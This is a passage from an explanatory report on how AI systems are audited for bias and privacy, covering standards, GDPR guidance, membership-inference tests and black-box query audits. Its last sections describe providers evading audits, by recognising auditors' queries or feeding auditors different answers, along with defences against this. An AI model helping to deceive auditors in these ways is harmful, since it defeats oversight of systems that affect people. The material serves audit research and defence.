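where b₁ is the coefficient of an outside data variable without race in the model, b₂ is its coefficient with race included, c is the remaining premium gap between the racial groups, and d measures how closely the variable is associated with race once the other variables are held fixed. The difference is zero only if c or d is exactly zero, which almost never happens in real data. The draft has no minimum size for the change, so nearly every outside variable would fail. In a logistic regression, adding race can change a coefficient even if the variable has no association with race.

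The draft also requires a separate yes-or-no variable for each estimated group, but it doesn't require a particular rule for using the probabilities to assign people to groups. If insurers assigned each person to the most likely group, they could overstate disparities, as Chen and colleagues found with mortgage records.

*Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the American Council of Life Insurers offered its own version in June 2024. Two years later, the Division had still adopted neither version. In June 2026 it reissued a bulletin that excuses all three kinds of insurer from describing such tests in their annual reports until the Division adopts testing rules, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. The rest of the governance regulation still applies.

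### General standards on bias and auditors

Two international documents cover bias in many kinds of AI system. One is ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report from 2021. It describes ways to measure bias at every stage from data collection to use, according to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), the record of its adoption by the European standards bodies. Technical reports give information and set no requirements, so an auditor can take a metric from this one but can't certify that a system complies with it.

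ISO/IEC TS 12791, published in October 2024, describes techniques for dealing with unwanted bias in systems that sort cases into classes or predict a number (ISO, 2024). Examples are a tool that accepts or rejects applicants and one that estimates a salary. These tasks don't include a chatbot's open-ended answers. Choosing a technique doesn't settle how much bias may remain.

ISO/IEC 42006 instead sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, meaning an organisation's policies and procedures for handling AI. It came out in 2025, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from the government of Luxembourg. The same list includes a new European standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists. Such standards may help a company find a competent auditor, but a certified management system is not evidence that a particular model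 treats groups equally, because a company could follow every procedure and still deploy a model with an impact ratio of 0.6.

### The European bias standard

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take "appropriate measures" against them. The Act does not specify a metric. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting the details in a standard called prEN 18283.

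The draft covers how to assess and treat bias, both in data and from design choices such as the algorithm. Davenport, the working group's convenor, outlined an early version in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025). That version had sections on managing, assessing and reducing bias, and the heading for measures of bias carried the note "help welcomed". The group had decided not to standardise the conditions for using sensitive data to find bias, partly because it did not know how to define "strictly necessary".

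DIN's *prEN 18283:2026* (2026) covers bias that the provider and deployer did not want, judged by their own specification of the system. A disparity that a company knowingly accepts might therefore fall outside the standard, even though the Act's duty to examine bias has no such exception.

The standard remains a draft. In February, its drafters aimed to send it to the European Commission by 15 June, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), and DIN lists an English version dated November 2026. Under a temporary fast-track procedure, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote if national members approve a draft at public enquiry. Comments from the enquiry are then held for the next edition, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Drafts can fail the enquiry, as a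 related one on quality management did in January 2026 after drawing 1,288 comments, although the final standard was published by July.

The drafters have more time than they expected because the high-risk duties, originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, have been postponed. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

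### Should a standard fix the metric?

A fixed metric lets outsiders compare results and leaves companies less room to choose a metric that flatters them. Buyers can compare two face recognition algorithms in NIST's tables because NIST tested both on the same photographs and at the same overall false match rate. New York's audits are harder to compare because employers could choose which data to use and some auditors calculated the ratios differently.

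The main objection is that the right metric depends on the use. NIST describes the relative importance of its two error rates as "highly application dependent". A false match can lead to a wrongful arrest in a police search, while a false non-match at an airport gate usually means a delay. In slides from an event held by CEN-CENELEC (2022), NIST's AI bias team argued that mathematical approaches alone cannot capture context or people's ability to contest a decision. Insurers have also objected to detailed rules. *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance* (Morelli) quotes an actuary at the insurers' trade association who called an early draft of Colorado's governance rules "extremely prescriptive" and apparently unworkable.

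Companies can also tune a system to the metric. A Colorado insurer could aim for a gap of 4.9 points and avoid having to look for its cause. A developer could reduce algorithm A's worst-to-best ratio from 4 to 1 by making the software worse for group 1, without improving it for anyone else. NIST publishes the underlying error rates beside the ratios, which makes this easier to spot.

These objections are stronger against a single metric for all AI systems than against a metric for one use. Face recognition testers can agree on what counts as an error, but employers and rejected applicants may disagree about who was qualified. A general standard can still require auditors to choose the metric before they see the results, and to publish the group sizes and rates used to calculate it.

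| Standard | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST face recognition tests | Procedure and error rates | Which summary to use; pass mark | In use; demographic tables last updated March 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 19795-10 | How to estimate and report group differences | How large a difference is acceptable | Published 2024; under revision |
| Colorado Regulation 10-1-1 | Governance and record-keeping | The test itself | In force |
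| Colorado draft testing rule | Procedure, metric and threshold for action | How to assign people to estimated groups | Not adopted |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Nothing binding; describes measures | Choice of metric; pass mark | Published 2021 |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Techniques for treating bias | How much bias may remain | Published 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Requirements for certification bodies | Whether a given model discriminates | Published 2025 |
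| prEN 18283 | Bias assessment and treatment for the AI Act | Bias that a company accepts, possibly | Draft |

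## Is there a standard privacy audit for AI models?

There is no standard privacy audit for AI models yet. As of December 2026, European regulators have a legal criterion for deciding whether a model gives away personal data, the French regulator has a procedure for applying it, and French agencies are building software to run the tests. But there is still no validated test with a pass mark. In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) reviewed European and US guidance in November and found nothing that explains how to validate a privacy test.

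### The European criterion

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so if a model trained on personal records counts as anonymous, its developer can share it without meeting the law's requirements. Otherwise, the developer and anyone else who uses the model need a legal basis to use it, and they must inform the people whose records it was trained on and let them exercise their rights.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) concluded that a model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone will extract that person's data directly from the model's parameters or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. A model built to reveal such data, for example by imitating a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous.

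Regulators have to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given its cost, the time it takes and the technology available. They may therefore accept less testing for a model that only a company's employees can access than for one that anyone can download.

The EDPB lists attacks that developers could test against, including membership inference and the reconstruction of training data. It warns that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tried. It sets no metric, and its only threshold is that the likelihood of obtaining personal data from the model be "insignificant". Developers must demonstrate compliance, and a regulator may find a breach of that duty if it cannot confirm from the documentation that the developer took effective measures, even if nobody has extracted any data.

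Hamburg's data protection authority took a different view in a discussion paper, arguing that large language models do not store personal data at all and that people therefore have no rights over the model itself. Brännvall and colleagues point out that a membership test cannot settle this disagreement, because it measures whether a model's behaviour depends on someone's data, not what the weights contain.

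### With and without one person's records

The EDPB's July 2026 draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, goes into more detail. The consultation ran until 30 October, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz, and the final text may differ.

Under the draft's three criteria, nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other data about the same person, or infer something about that person from it. Data that meet all three are anonymous, while data that fail any of them need further analysis. The inference criterion matters most for AI models, since a model seldom contains separate records that anyone could isolate or link.

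Under the draft, an inference breaches the criterion if it concerns an identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and depends on that person's own records. Like Shokri and colleagues' definition of leakage, the draft excludes inferences from general patterns, such as a bank using old loan data to judge a new applicant.

The best way to check for this dependence is to trace how someone would draw the inference. That may be impossible with an opaque model, so the EDPB proposes using the same process to build two models, one from the original data and one from the same data without John Smith's records. If both models reveal the same thing about him, the information comes from the population at large, and if only the first does, it comes from his records.

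Differential privacy limits the same difference. If someone believes with probability p that John Smith is in the data, and δ is zero, then after seeing the model they can believe it with a probability of at most

e^ε × p / (e^ε × p + 1 − p)

When ε is 1, a belief of 1% can rise to 2.7%. The EDPB asks whether the change is significant enough for someone to act on, but it doesn't mention differential privacy or give a figure.

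Comparing models trained with and without John Smith's data is expensive for a large model, because the developer would have to train it again. Training is also partly random, so the two models could differ for reasons unrelated to his data. Membership inference is a cheaper way to estimate the difference his data makes. If the developer has deleted the training data, nobody can repeat the comparison, but the developer can still try to show that general knowledge would have supported the same inference about him.

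The draft counts an attack as successful even if it works against only one person in a large dataset, provided the attacker can tell when it has worked. If someone estimates the salaries of a whole workforce, gets one right and cannot tell which, the attack does not count.

### The French procedure

CNIL, the French data protection authority, turns the EDPB's opinion into steps for developers in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). CNIL expects an analysis of every model trained on personal data.

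The developer starts by looking for signs that the model may have memorised personal records. Some concern the training data:

- names, faces, addresses or exact dates of birth
- rare or unusual records
- duplicates

Other warning signs concern the model. CNIL checks whether it has many parameters relative to the amount of training data, fits that data too closely, lacks differential privacy, or was fine-tuned on personal data. Two further signs are that the model generates content similar to its training data and that researchers have successfully attacked similar models.

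One warning sign can be enough to require attack tests. CNIL gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from air pollution, trained on patients' locations, medical histories and habits. Some areas have few patients in the training data, so those patients' records stand out, and an attacker might use the model's scores to find out whether they have cancer. A developer who finds no warning signs still cannot conclude that the model has memorised nothing, and CNIL expects most models trained on personal data to need attack tests.

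The recommended tests include prompting a generative model to repeat its training data, membership inference, and attempts to reconstruct training records. CNIL advises starting with the easiest attack. If that attack succeeds, the developer can stop and assume that every type of data in the training set is equally exposed, or continue with harder attacks to find out which types are exposed.

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model on medical reports after the model was trained on public text. Simple prompts then get the model to reveal personal data from the public text. The hospital can assume the medical reports are just as easy to extract, which would require strict safeguards, or test whether they are harder to extract.

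The developer must keep a record of the analysis, which should cover the measures taken for each source of data, the range of attackers considered from weakest to strongest, any theoretical reasons to expect the model to resist attacks, and the test results. CNIL also recommends repeating the analysis as attacks improve. If someone later extracts personal data from the model, the developer may have to notify CNIL within 72 hours, and CNIL can require the developer to retrain or withdraw the model. The developer is not necessarily at fault if its analysis was sound and the attack was new and unforeseeable.

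A model that fails can still be deployed in a service that blocks direct access to it, restricts who can use it and alters its answers. Use of the service may then fall outside the GDPR, but in every such case the provider must run attack tests on the whole system.

CNIL sets out what developers should try and document, but it gives no minimum number of records to test, no maximum error rate for the attack, and no success rate that would count as insignificant. Two developers could therefore follow the same procedure with tests that differ greatly in their power to detect leakage.

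Findata, Finland's authority for the secondary use of health data, makes a similar judgement case by case. According to Brännvall and colleagues, researchers who want to take a trained model out of a secure environment fill in a form with 28 questions, including whether they have tested the model's resistance to attacks.

### A shared software library

Developers who want to run these attacks must search a large, scattered research literature, and most of the code needs a lot of work before a company can use it. In *PANAME* (Privacy Auditing of AI Models, 2025), the regulator CNIL announced an 18-month project to build a common software library for privacy tests.

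Four partners share the work. PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital regulation, does most of the development. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, contributes its knowledge of attacks, and the research project IPoP provides scientific leadership. CNIL runs the project and supplies the legal framework.

CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026) invited companies, laboratories and public bodies in the EU to try the library on their own models, without payment. A workshop on 13 April was to open the first round of tests. The partners could then choose the most active testers for a second, more thorough round. The application form included a question about whether testers could supply the shadow models that some attacks require.

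The partners planned to publish the library in autumn 2026 and make all or part of it open source. There was no sign of a published version by early December.

A common library should make tests easier to run and compare. It will not by itself show how much leakage the tests can detect, and the project documents do not define a passing score.

### The US guide to differential privacy claims

NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) has a narrower purpose. It explains how buyers can judge claims such as a software vendor's promise that differential privacy makes it impossible to identify anyone in a database. NIST published the final version, SP 800-226, in March 2025.

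Brännvall and colleagues summarise the guide's rough starting points for ε. A value of 0.1 generally gives strong protection, and values below 1 are considered reasonable. Many organisations have used values between 1 and 20, but values near the top of that range may not give meaningful protection.

The same ε can mean different things, so a buyer also has to ask what the guarantee covers. If the guarantee protects single records and a patient has 20 of them, an ε of 0.5 per record allows an ε of up to 10 for the patient. The ε values of repeated releases also add up. A hospital that publishes four sets of statistics from the same records, each with an ε of 0.5, could reach a total ε of 2.

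A guarantee also depends on correct software, which ordinary testing cannot establish. NIST gives the example of two programs that add random noise to a result, one of them using the wrong amount. Both might return 42, and a tester cannot detect the fault from that single output because it affects how often the program returns each number. A trained model is also a single output of a random process, which is why the audit that refuted a published guarantee needed so many training runs.

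According to Brännvall and colleagues, the guide describes audits as useful for finding such errors but unable to prove that a guarantee holds. It doesn't explain how to validate an audit or specify which ε to accept. NIST quotes Gary Howarth, a co-author of the guide, as saying, "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness."

### What a clean test can miss

Brännvall and colleagues, who work at the Swedish research institute RISE, show with a simple calculation why a clean result may mean little. Suppose an auditor runs a membership inference attack on 1,000 training records, and the attack wrongly flags one in 1,000 records that were not used in training. If the model leaks nothing, the attack will still flag one training record on average. The number of flags, X, follows a binomial distribution, so

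P(X ≥ 3) = 8.0% and P(X ≥ 4) = 1.9%

By the usual 5% standard, the auditor can report a leak only if there are at least four flags.

Now suppose the model leaks the records of two people and the attack always flags both. The total reaches four only if the attack also flags at least two other people by chance, which happens 26% of the time. The auditor detects the leak 63% of the time when three people are exposed, and always when four are.

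Real attacks do not flag every exposed record, and the detection limit rises quickly when they miss some:

| Share of exposed records that the attack flags | Exposed records needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| All | 4 |
| Half | 12 |
| One in ten | 67 |

These figures apply when the number of exposed records among the 1,000 is fixed. If the 1,000 are a random sample from a larger training set, that number also varies by chance, and the limit for a perfect attack rises to about seven.

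Testing more records lowers the limit as a percentage but raises it as a number of people. With 100,000 records and the same error rate, chance produces about 100 flags and the auditor needs 118. The limit for a perfect attack is then 0.036% of the records, or about 36 people. The EDPB's criterion protects every individual, so a larger test of this kind does not solve the problem.

An auditor can also use a test result to set an upper limit on the share of records that are exposed. If the attack flags exactly one of the 1,000 records, as expected by chance, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.37% are exposed, provided that the attack flags every exposed record. If it flags only one in ten exposed records, the limit rises to about 3.8%. An auditor who doesn't know what share of exposed records the attack would flag can't tell which limit applies.

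### Averages and individuals

An attack's average success rate can understate the risk to the people whose records are most exposed. Brännvall and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attack identified 4% of the training records at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but identified the most exposed record 99.9% of the time at the same false positive rate.

An auditor can report results for the most exposed records separately, but measuring one person's risk takes many training runs. The auditor needs on the order of 1,000 models trained without a given record to estimate a false positive rate of 0.1% for that record.

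This matters when someone asks a company to erase their data. Suppose the company tested its model before release, found no significant leakage on average and then deleted the training data. The company can learn very little from that test about whether the model leaks this person's data, and it can no longer run a better one.

Removing a record and retraining the model can also expose someone else. In another experiment that Brännvall and colleagues describe, researchers removed the 10% of records most exposed to an attack and trained new models on the rest. Some records that had been safe were then exposed, probably because they were now the most unusual ones left. An audit result showing that one person's record is safe may therefore no longer hold after another person's data are removed and the model is retrained.

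### Validating a privacy test

Brännvall and colleagues want auditors to treat a privacy test like a laboratory measurement. Before relying on a test, auditors would try it on cases where the leakage is known, to establish the smallest leakage it reliably detects, whether it tends to overestimate or underestimate leakage, and how uncertain its results are.

Other fields require evidence of what a test can miss. Under EU rules on drug residues in food-producing animals, a laboratory may use a screening method only if it wrongly clears no more than 5% of samples that break the limit. Makers of medical diagnostic tests have to state the smallest amount their product can detect. NIST has asked US agencies to document that their de-identification tests "were validated for that purpose", but it did not explain how to validate them.

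Anonymeter, a tool that measures privacy risk in synthetic data, was tested on datasets in which a known share of the records were copies of real ones, to check that the measured risk rose with the share of copies. It generally did, but one of the tool's three attacks failed this check on two datasets. Users would not have discovered this weakness from a result showing little or no risk.

Validation also allows a stricter rule for passing. An auditor could compare the upper confidence limit of the measured leakage, instead of the best estimate, with the threshold. If a regulator would accept at most 0.5% of records exposed, a model with an estimate of 0.3% and an upper limit of 0.7% would pass on the estimate but fail on the upper limit. This rule would reject some safe models, but it would stop developers from passing just because their test was small.

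Brännvall and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with a laboratory has limits. A chemist can prepare a sample with a known amount of a drug and expect the next sample to behave similarly. But an attack that works well on one model may work badly on another, because its success depends on the data and how the developer trained the model. Attacks also improve, so a test validated this year may be too weak next year. This is a serious problem for models whose weights are public, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

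Planting canaries in the training data of the model under test removes part of this difficulty. If the attack misses canaries designed to be easy to detect, its failure to flag real people is poor evidence of safety. The auditor can use the share of canaries it flags to estimate its sensitivity on that model, but still has to assume that the real records most at risk behave like the canaries.

Brännvall and colleagues argue that privacy tests should be validated, but they do not validate any in their paper. They suggest an open collection of reference cases with known leakage that auditors could use to compare their tools. Someone would still have to decide how much leakage is acceptable, which they regard as a legal question. They know of no data protection authority that has set a maximum ε.

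## What can an outside auditor learn by querying a system?

An auditor with black-box access can measure how often a system favours one group over another without knowing how the system works. The auditor submits randomly drawn inputs from each group and compares the selection rates, s₁ and s₂. With n queries per group, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about

1.96 × √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / n)

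Since s(1 − s) is never more than 0.25, the margin is never more than 1.96 × √(0.5 / n). Setting this to 0.05 gives

n = 0.5 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 770

About 770 queries per group are always enough to measure the gap between groups to within 5 percentage points, regardless of the model's size or how many people it has scored.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many queries. A margin of 2 points takes about 4,800 queries per group, and a margin of 1 point takes about 19,200. Many of the gaps that auditors have found in language models that screen résumés are only 2 or 3 points, which is too small for 770 random queries to detect reliably. Auditors need fewer queries if they use matched inputs instead of random ones.

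### Attempts to use fewer queries

Online services often charge for queries or limit their number. Active auditing is meant to reduce the number needed by choosing each batch of queries based on earlier answers. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) does this with two small stand-in models. The auditor trains one to show the largest possible gap between groups and the other to show the smallest, while requiring both to give roughly the same scores as the audited system on every text queried so far. The true gap probably lies between the two. The auditor then queries the texts on which the stand-ins disagree most, retrains both and repeats the process.

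Hartmann and colleagues measured gaps in AUC. In their first test, AUC was the chance that a hate speech classifier scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, and the classifier had a planted gap of about 0.14. In the second, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini identified people's professions from their biographies. The table gives the number of queries needed for the average error to fall below a target.

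| System | Target error | Random queries from each group | Stand-ins with random queries | Stand-ins with chosen queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech classifier | 0.02 | 5,956 | 457 | 144 |
| Hate speech classifier | 0.05 | 452 | 137 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 1,748 | 512 | 340 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 212 | 210 | 148 |

At the stricter target, most of the saving in queries came from the stand-ins, even when the queries were random. The method helped less with the commercial model, whose true gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap itself. The researchers could count queries this way because they knew the true gaps. A real auditor would have to use the distance between the two stand-ins to judge when to stop.

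An auditor can also use fewer queries by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because, if repeated after every answer, it will eventually give a significant result by chance. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) instead compares two explanations of the answers so far, the best one in which the gap is above 5 points and the best one in which it is not. The auditor reports a violation when the first explanation makes the answers at least 16 times as likely as the second does, and compliance when the second makes them about five times as likely as the first does. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, the audit is inconclusive.

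The method worked well when the gap was large. On one set of income data, where a model's selection rates for men and women differed by 17 percentage points, it found the violation in all 20 runs after an average of 191 queries. On another, with a gap of 9 percentage points, it needed an average of 2,349 queries and found the violation in 15 of 20 runs; the other five were inconclusive. The average fell to 708 queries when the auditor could also see the raw scores behind the decisions, but the test then measured the gap in average scores rather than the gap in decisions.

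The sequential audit did much worse near the threshold. When true positive rates differed by 7.5 points, it reached the right verdict in only four of 20 runs and was inconclusive in the others. An audit with a fixed sample was right every time, but it examined all 3,362 relevant cases in the pool, so an error was very unlikely. Pitsiorlas and colleagues acknowledge that their stopping rules do not guarantee a particular rate of false alarms.

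### Guarantees about a model that can change

A company may replace its model after an audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) examines how much an audit can guarantee if the new model only has to give the same answers to the auditor's queries. For a type of model flexible enough to fit any data, the gaps that the new model could have span a range of

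2 − (share of group 1 queried + share of group 2 queried)

A gap can be anywhere from −1 to 1, a full range of 2. An auditor who had queried 10% of each group could only narrow that range to 1.8, which is almost no guarantee. The formula depends on how many people the auditor queried from each group, not which ones, so for such models no strategy for choosing queries beats random sampling.

This result is compatible with the savings from active auditing, because Hartmann and colleagues estimated the gap of a model that did not change. Real models are also less flexible than the theorem assumes. In experiments on three datasets, simple models left little room for a later change when trained on the two larger datasets, but the most flexible models left nearly the full range open on two of the three datasets.

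An auditor can repeat the test at intervals, but repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. Twelve monthly tests of a fair system, each at the 5% significance level, have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result.

### What queries cannot show

An auditor who tests a system with invented applications can miss a gap that depends on who really applies. Suppose a hiring tool selects 70% of applicants with a degree and 30% of those without, whatever their sex. If the auditor gives degrees to half of the invented men and half of the invented women, the tool will select 50% of each. But if 60% of the men who really apply have degrees and only 40% of the women do, the tool selects 54% of the men and 46% of the women. To find this gap, the auditor needs the employer's records, or at least good information about its applicants.

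**How the company uses the output.** Queries may reveal a score but not the employer's cut-off or how often recruiters overrule the software. As the New York audits illustrated, a tool can have a much lower impact ratio when an employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants than when the cut-off is the median score. An outsider may also be unable to tell whether an answer came from the model or from a filter the company placed in front of it.

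An outside auditor who finds a disparity may have difficulty learning why it exists, because the cause may lie in the training data or in what the developer told the model to predict. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives an example from Facebook. Around 2017, the software that ranked posts in users' feeds began to give emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of the weighting only in 2021, from a whistleblower. Someone studying feeds from outside might have noticed the angry posts, but would have had difficulty tracing them to the weighting.

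**Whether a better model was available.** Developers can train many models on the same data that are about equally accurate but treat groups differently. An outside auditor can query only the one that the company chose. Finding a less discriminatory alternative usually means training other models on the company's data, or at least seeing the ones it rejected. (Such a search can matter in a discrimination case.)

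An auditor with access to a language model's weights can detect memorised training passages that are too unlikely to appear in any realistic number of queries. Querying is also a weak test of a differential privacy guarantee, as the black-box versions of the one-run audits showed.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need much more than queries. They make five criticisms of black-box methods:

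- A system has too many possible inputs for an auditor to test, so rare failures escape notice.
- The auditor cannot study the parts of a system separately.
- The choice of test inputs can bias the result, and a system can pass simple discrimination tests while its reasoning remains biased.
- Explanations of individual decisions that rely only on inputs and outputs are often wrong.
- The results give developers little help in fixing a problem.

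White-box access addresses several of these weaknesses. An auditor with the model's weights can calculate how small changes to an input affect the output, and use this to search directly for failures instead of guessing. The auditor can also examine how the model represents a trait internally, as Karvonen and Marks did when they neutralised the representation of race in models that screened résumés. Finally, the auditor can train the model a little further to see whether harmful abilities emerge.

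Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code, training data, details of how the company uses the system and the results of its internal tests. Developers worry that auditors could leak valuable weights, so Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it.

Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithm auditing company, rejected all five criticisms in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe. She argues that an audit has to determine whether something is going wrong, and that the engineers who will fix the problem should find out where it is. In her view, an auditor who was also paid to make repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only those that are easy to repair. She does not mind what a system's reasoning looks like as long as it consistently passes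 a good set of discrimination tests. She thinks most explanations of algorithms are nonsense, including those that rely on more access.

O'Neil also denies that black-box auditors have to rely on artificial inputs. Her company uses all the historical data it can get and examines how the system treated real people. But the two sides mean different things by "black box". An auditor who can only send queries does not have those records. Casper and colleagues would probably class access to them as outside-the-box access, so O'Neil's practice supports part of their case.

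O'Neil's main argument is persuasive when the harm is defined and the affected group is known. Bommasani and colleagues found disparities at individual employers without learning what caused them, and the affected applicants lost the same opportunities whatever the cause. Her argument is weaker for rare failures, which may not have occurred yet, and for privacy leakage, because an auditor can learn little from records of past decisions about what a model has memorised.

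Companies can also restrict an audit when they supply the data. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, describes how O'Neil's company audited HireVue, a maker of video interview software. The audit covered one narrow hiring test, not HireVue's whole process for evaluating candidates, but HireVue's press release presented it as a success.

### Deciding how much access an audit needs

Cen and Alur take a position between the two. They treat black-box access as the minimum, because only the finished model shows what a system does. The same training data or code can produce models that behave very differently. When the social network X published an outline of its recommendation system, readers learned that about half of the posts it showed came from accounts the user followed, but they could not tell from the outline how X would treat a particular user.

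Querying a system also doesn't have to expose trade secrets, and an auditor can reuse the same test after the company changes its model. Cen and Alur compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every component.

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test and use the claim being tested to decide what else the auditor needs. The auditor states the requirement precisely, for example that selection rates may differ by no more than 5 percentage points, and sets an acceptable rate of false alarms. The auditor then lists the assumptions needed to get from the available evidence to a verdict. Further access is needed wherever the auditor cannot justify an assumption. To calculate the impact ratios in New York's law, an auditor needs the tool's outputs and a realistic set of applicants, but probably not the weights. An auditor who wants to know what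 the developers intended needs documents or interviews.

The auditor also has to choose whether to presume that the system complies. Suppose an audit with 200 queries per group finds a gap of 3 points when selection rates are near 50%. The margin of error is about 10 points, so the true gap could be zero or well above the 5-point limit. This evidence is too weak to prove either compliance or a violation, so the system passes if the auditor presumes compliance and fails otherwise. With 10,000 queries per group, the margin would shrink to 1.4 points, and a system with the same measured gap would pass under either presumption.

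Presuming compliance therefore rewards a company for providing as little evidence as possible, while presuming non-compliance gives it a reason to provide more. Cen and Alur note that New York's rules call for enough data for a "statistically significant" audit without stating which presumption applies. If auditors presume that a tool is fair and it is, no amount of data should produce a significant result except by chance.

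### When the company can recognise the audit

All these calculations assume that the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else. Regulators often have to announce an audit in advance, and a company may be able to distinguish an auditor's queries from its customers'. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators ran to look for scams in its public library of advertisements, and deleted the advertisements that those searches would find (cited in Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026, *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*).

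Audits can also go wrong without deception. During a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook, the platform changed its algorithm without notice, according to the same paper.

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor whose only source is an interface the company controls cannot distinguish a fair system from an unfair one that gives the auditor different answers than it gives users. Sending more queries does not help. A few false answers can change the outcome when a result is close to a threshold, since in an audit with 200 queries per group, each one changes the measured gap between groups by half a percentage point.

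### Checking answers independently

The basic safeguard is to check some answers against a source that the company does not control. An auditor might repeat a query as an ordinary customer, or ask people who have used the service what it told them. If the company changed a share a of its answers and the auditor checks k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one changed answer is

1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

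If the company changed 5% of its answers and the auditor can check 50, the chance of finding at least one changed answer is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If the company changed only 1%, the chance drops to about 40%, and the auditor would need about 300 checks to raise it to 95%. These figures assume that the company cannot tell which answers the auditor will check. If it could recognise half of them and answered those honestly, the chance in the first example would drop to about 72%.

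A single mismatch is proof only if the two sources would otherwise agree completely, and they seldom do. For example, one source may record users' sex while the auditor has to guess it from names in the other. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore test whether there are more mismatches than honest error would produce. They simulated an audit on census data with a method that guessed sex correctly 94.2% of the time, so about 5.8% of comparisons would disagree even if the company were honest. In 127 checks, an honest company would average about seven mismatches and would have 13 or more only about 3% of the time.

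In the simulation, an auditor who spent 127 of 750 queries on such checks detected concealment 70% of the time. The auditor has to estimate the honest error rate from independent data, such as a census, because a company that supplied the figure itself could set it high enough to explain away any mismatches.

When no second source exists, an auditor can use prior knowledge of the task. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that uses a set of cases with known correct answers. If the company's answers contain more mistakes than a competent model should make, the auditor has grounds for suspicion. The auditor must keep these cases secret, because a company that knew them could always find answers that looked both fair and accurate.

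The researchers simulated audits of up to 5,000 cases in four settings. In one, the model had to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities, and the gap that a company could hide shrank to zero as the number of cases grew. In the other three, which included predicting whether someone had a job, a company could still hide part of the gap even in the largest audits. Competent models make similar numbers of mistakes on an easy task like recognising smiles, so an unusual number stands out. Many decisions that auditors care about, such as who will repay a loan, are more like the harder tasks.

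### Hiding the queries

A company cannot give auditors special answers if it does not know which queries are theirs. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose hiding the queries with private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up a database entry without revealing which one.

1. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of cases, of which the auditor will use only some.
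2. The company runs its system on every case and sends the auditor a digital fingerprint of the full set of answers. The fingerprint reveals none of the answers but lets the auditor detect any later change to them.
3. The auditor retrieves the answers for a random sample of cases. The company cannot see which ones, and the auditor learns nothing about the rest.

Looking up an entry is much faster than running a whole model on encrypted data. In tests, one lookup in a database of about a gigabyte took roughly a tenth of a second.

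A company could still falsify its answers to the full set, but it would have to change many more of them to be confident of passing, which would make the company easier to catch with independent checks. Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for credit, criminal justice and hate speech data, assuming that a company wanted to hide half of its gap and have an 80% chance of passing. The hidden sample often roughly doubled the auditor's chance of catching the company.

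The chance of finding anything wrong remained very low for small groups, because changing a few answers makes a large difference to a small group's selection rate. On the hate speech data, where the smaller language group made up 8% of cases, even 50 independent checks would rarely have found a problem. The figures come from formulas, not from audits of real companies. They also assume a number of changed answers that would be enough for the company to pass, but the paper does not prove that the company would need to change that many.

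### Cryptographic proofs

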